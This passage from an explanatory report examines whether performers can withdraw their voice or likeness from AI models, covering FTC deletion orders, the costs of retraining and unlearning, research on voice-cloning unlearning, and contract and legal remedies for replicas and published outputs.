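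Other settlements followed. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the doorbell-camera maker Ring had to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete models derived from its face-recognition data. That year Amazon also paid $25 million to settle a case over its Alexa assistant, and agreed to delete certain children's voice recordings and not to use them for training.

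These orders show that American authorities will treat a model as the proceeds of improper collection. Paul Lehrman's account is similar, since he says that Lovo's employee promised him his recordings were for research only. But the FTC decides whether to act, and a performer can't demand an order. The company must also have broken the law when it collected or handled the data, so someone who gave proper consent in 2022 and regrets it in 2026 has no case. The agency does not appear to have ordered the deletion of any large general-purpose model. All of these orders were settlements, so no court had to decide how far the FTC's power extends.

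Private agreements have differed on what happens to models that are already trained. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but not the models it had trained. Suno agreed with Warner to retire its earlier song generators when it released licensed ones. Warner had a lawsuit and a large catalogue to bargain with, which a session singer seeking the same terms would not have.

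### Taking one person out of a model

The only certain way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to retrain it without that data. This might take days for a small voice model, but it could cost many millions of dollars for a large general-purpose model, and the next request would require retraining again. Developers could apply requests together when they train the next version, which many do at least once a year, but they would also have to retire the old version. Hutiri, Scheuerman and their colleagues at Sony AI note that once developers train second- and third-generation models on synthetic data from the first, nobody can trace the people whose work made that data possible. Retraining the newest model without the narrator's recordings then removes nothing, because it learned from an older model's imitations.

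Developers can make removal cheaper if they plan for it. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into separate groups, training one small model on each, and combining the small models' outputs. If a developer puts 5,000 narrators into 20 groups of 250 and one narrator leaves, it has to retrain only one small model, or 5% of the total. With *S* groups and *k* narrators who leave at the same time, spread at random, the expected share to retrain is

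$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}$$

With 20 groups, ten departures require retraining about 40% of the system, and fifty require retraining about 92%. Grouping therefore saves little retraining when many people leave together, as they might after a scandal. Each small model also learns from fewer voices. In the experiments, removal was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records but only 1.36 times faster on a harder image task, where accuracy also fell.

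FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, applies a related idea to large data owners. Each owner trains its own module, and whoever runs the model can switch that module off without retraining anything. This could suit a record label or a newspaper. A single narrator has too little data for a module of her own, so she would depend on whoever controlled the module containing her recordings.

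Most research concerns approximate unlearning, in which the developer trains the finished model a little further so that it does badly on the chosen data and well on everything else. This takes little computation, but it may only hide the information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a language model's other abilities. The treated models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When the researchers rounded off the weights, a routine step that lets a model run on smaller computers, the figure rose to 83%. If a company certified that it had "unlearned" a performer, she would have no practical way to check.

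### Why a model can still copy someone it never heard

Voices raise a different difficulty because a zero-shot cloner can copy a person's voice from a short clip, even if that person isn't in its training data. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), Taesoo Kim, Jinju Kim and colleagues measured how this affects unlearning. They trained a speech model based on Meta's VoiceBox design and chose ten speakers for it to forget.

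The researchers first retrained the model without the ten speakers, which is the legal ideal of complete removal. Then they tried their own method on the original model. They trained it so that, when given text and a clip of one of the ten, it would produce what the original would have produced from the text alone, which is speech in a more or less random voice. Training continued as normal on all the other speakers. Speaker-recognition software then scored how closely the output matched the voice in the clip, where 1 is a perfect match.

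| Model | Match to the ten speakers | Match to other speakers | Words wrong for other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.65 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.69 | 0.64 | 2.3% |
| Trained not to copy the ten | 0.17 | 0.63 | 2.5% |

Complete retraining made almost no difference. The model could still imitate the ten people from a clip because it had learned from everybody else how voices vary. The targeted method worked, but it reduced resemblance for the other speakers by about 3% and caused a few more word errors. Requests from a union with tens of thousands of members would be a much harder test than ten speakers.

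A developer needs recordings of a person to teach a model not to copy that person, and a register that blocks cloning needs a sample to compare against. If an actor has a company delete every trace of his voice, the company cannot recognise it when a stranger later uploads a clip of him. An actor who mainly fears being cloned should probably ask the company to keep one sample, stored securely and used only for blocking.

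Controls applied when a model generates speech can protect people whom deletion can't. A company can check permission when a user makes a request, or require whoever uploads a clip to prove that the voice is theirs. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) describes another option, which adjusts the model's internal signals during generation to steer it away from a protected voice. This needs no retraining and can cover people who were never in the training data.

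All of these work only if whoever runs the model wants them to. If a developer has published the weights, users can remove a filter from their own copies. Targeted unlearning is harder to undo because it changes the weights themselves, but a user with a few minutes of the actor's speech could probably train the voice back in. The developer can't recall the copies either, so most people lose the chance to withdraw from a model once its weights are published.

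### Outputs already published

Consent is hardest to withdraw from a finished film. Under the film agreement, an actor who gave valid consent can't have his replica's scenes removed, and even one who didn't consent can get only money from the arbitrator. The NO FAKES Act would cap the length of a licence but allow sales of finished recordings to continue if the contract permits it. In Europe, the right to erasure doesn't apply where keeping the material is necessary for freedom of expression, which would protect most films and news reports.

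If one supporting actor could pull a film years after its release, nobody would finance it, and the rest of the cast would lose their residuals. Advertisements are easier to end because nobody expects them to last. An advertiser must stop using a commercial at the end of the maximum period unless the performer agrees to continue. The advertiser doesn't have to delete the commercial, and an old post may stay in a social media feed without further payment, but under the contract with SAG-AFTRA the advertiser has to take the post down if the performer or the union asks. If it leaves the commercial on its YouTube channel without permission, it has to pay double the minimum rate, for up to two years.

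A person who never consented is in a stronger position in court. A New York judge, for example, can order an advertiser to stop using her voice, but the order doesn't bind people who have already downloaded the clip.

| What the person wants to end | What contracts allow | What the law allows | What is technically possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored scan or recording | Films: the studio keeps it. Commercials: replicas must be deleted after the period of use, with written certification | EU: erasure if consent was the only ground. Illinois: destruction of voiceprints and face scans. Elsewhere in the US: little | Easy, except for copies held by others |
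| A replica or voice clone of that person | Films: new consent for each production, and suspension during strikes. Commercials: deletion after the period of use | EU: erasure on the same terms as the recordings. US: court orders against unauthorised uses under some state laws | Easy, but anyone with a clip can make another |
| A general-purpose model trained partly on their data | Nothing for individual performers; a large owner may negotiate the model's retirement | EU: possible only if the model still holds personal data. US: FTC orders after unlawful collection | Retraining is certain but expensive; separable training must be planned in advance; approximate unlearning is unreliable |
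| Outputs already published | Films: none. Commercials: use ends after the period, with removal of old social media posts on request | Court orders and takedowns for unauthorised uses; free-expression exceptions for films and news | The publisher can remove its own copy but not other people's |
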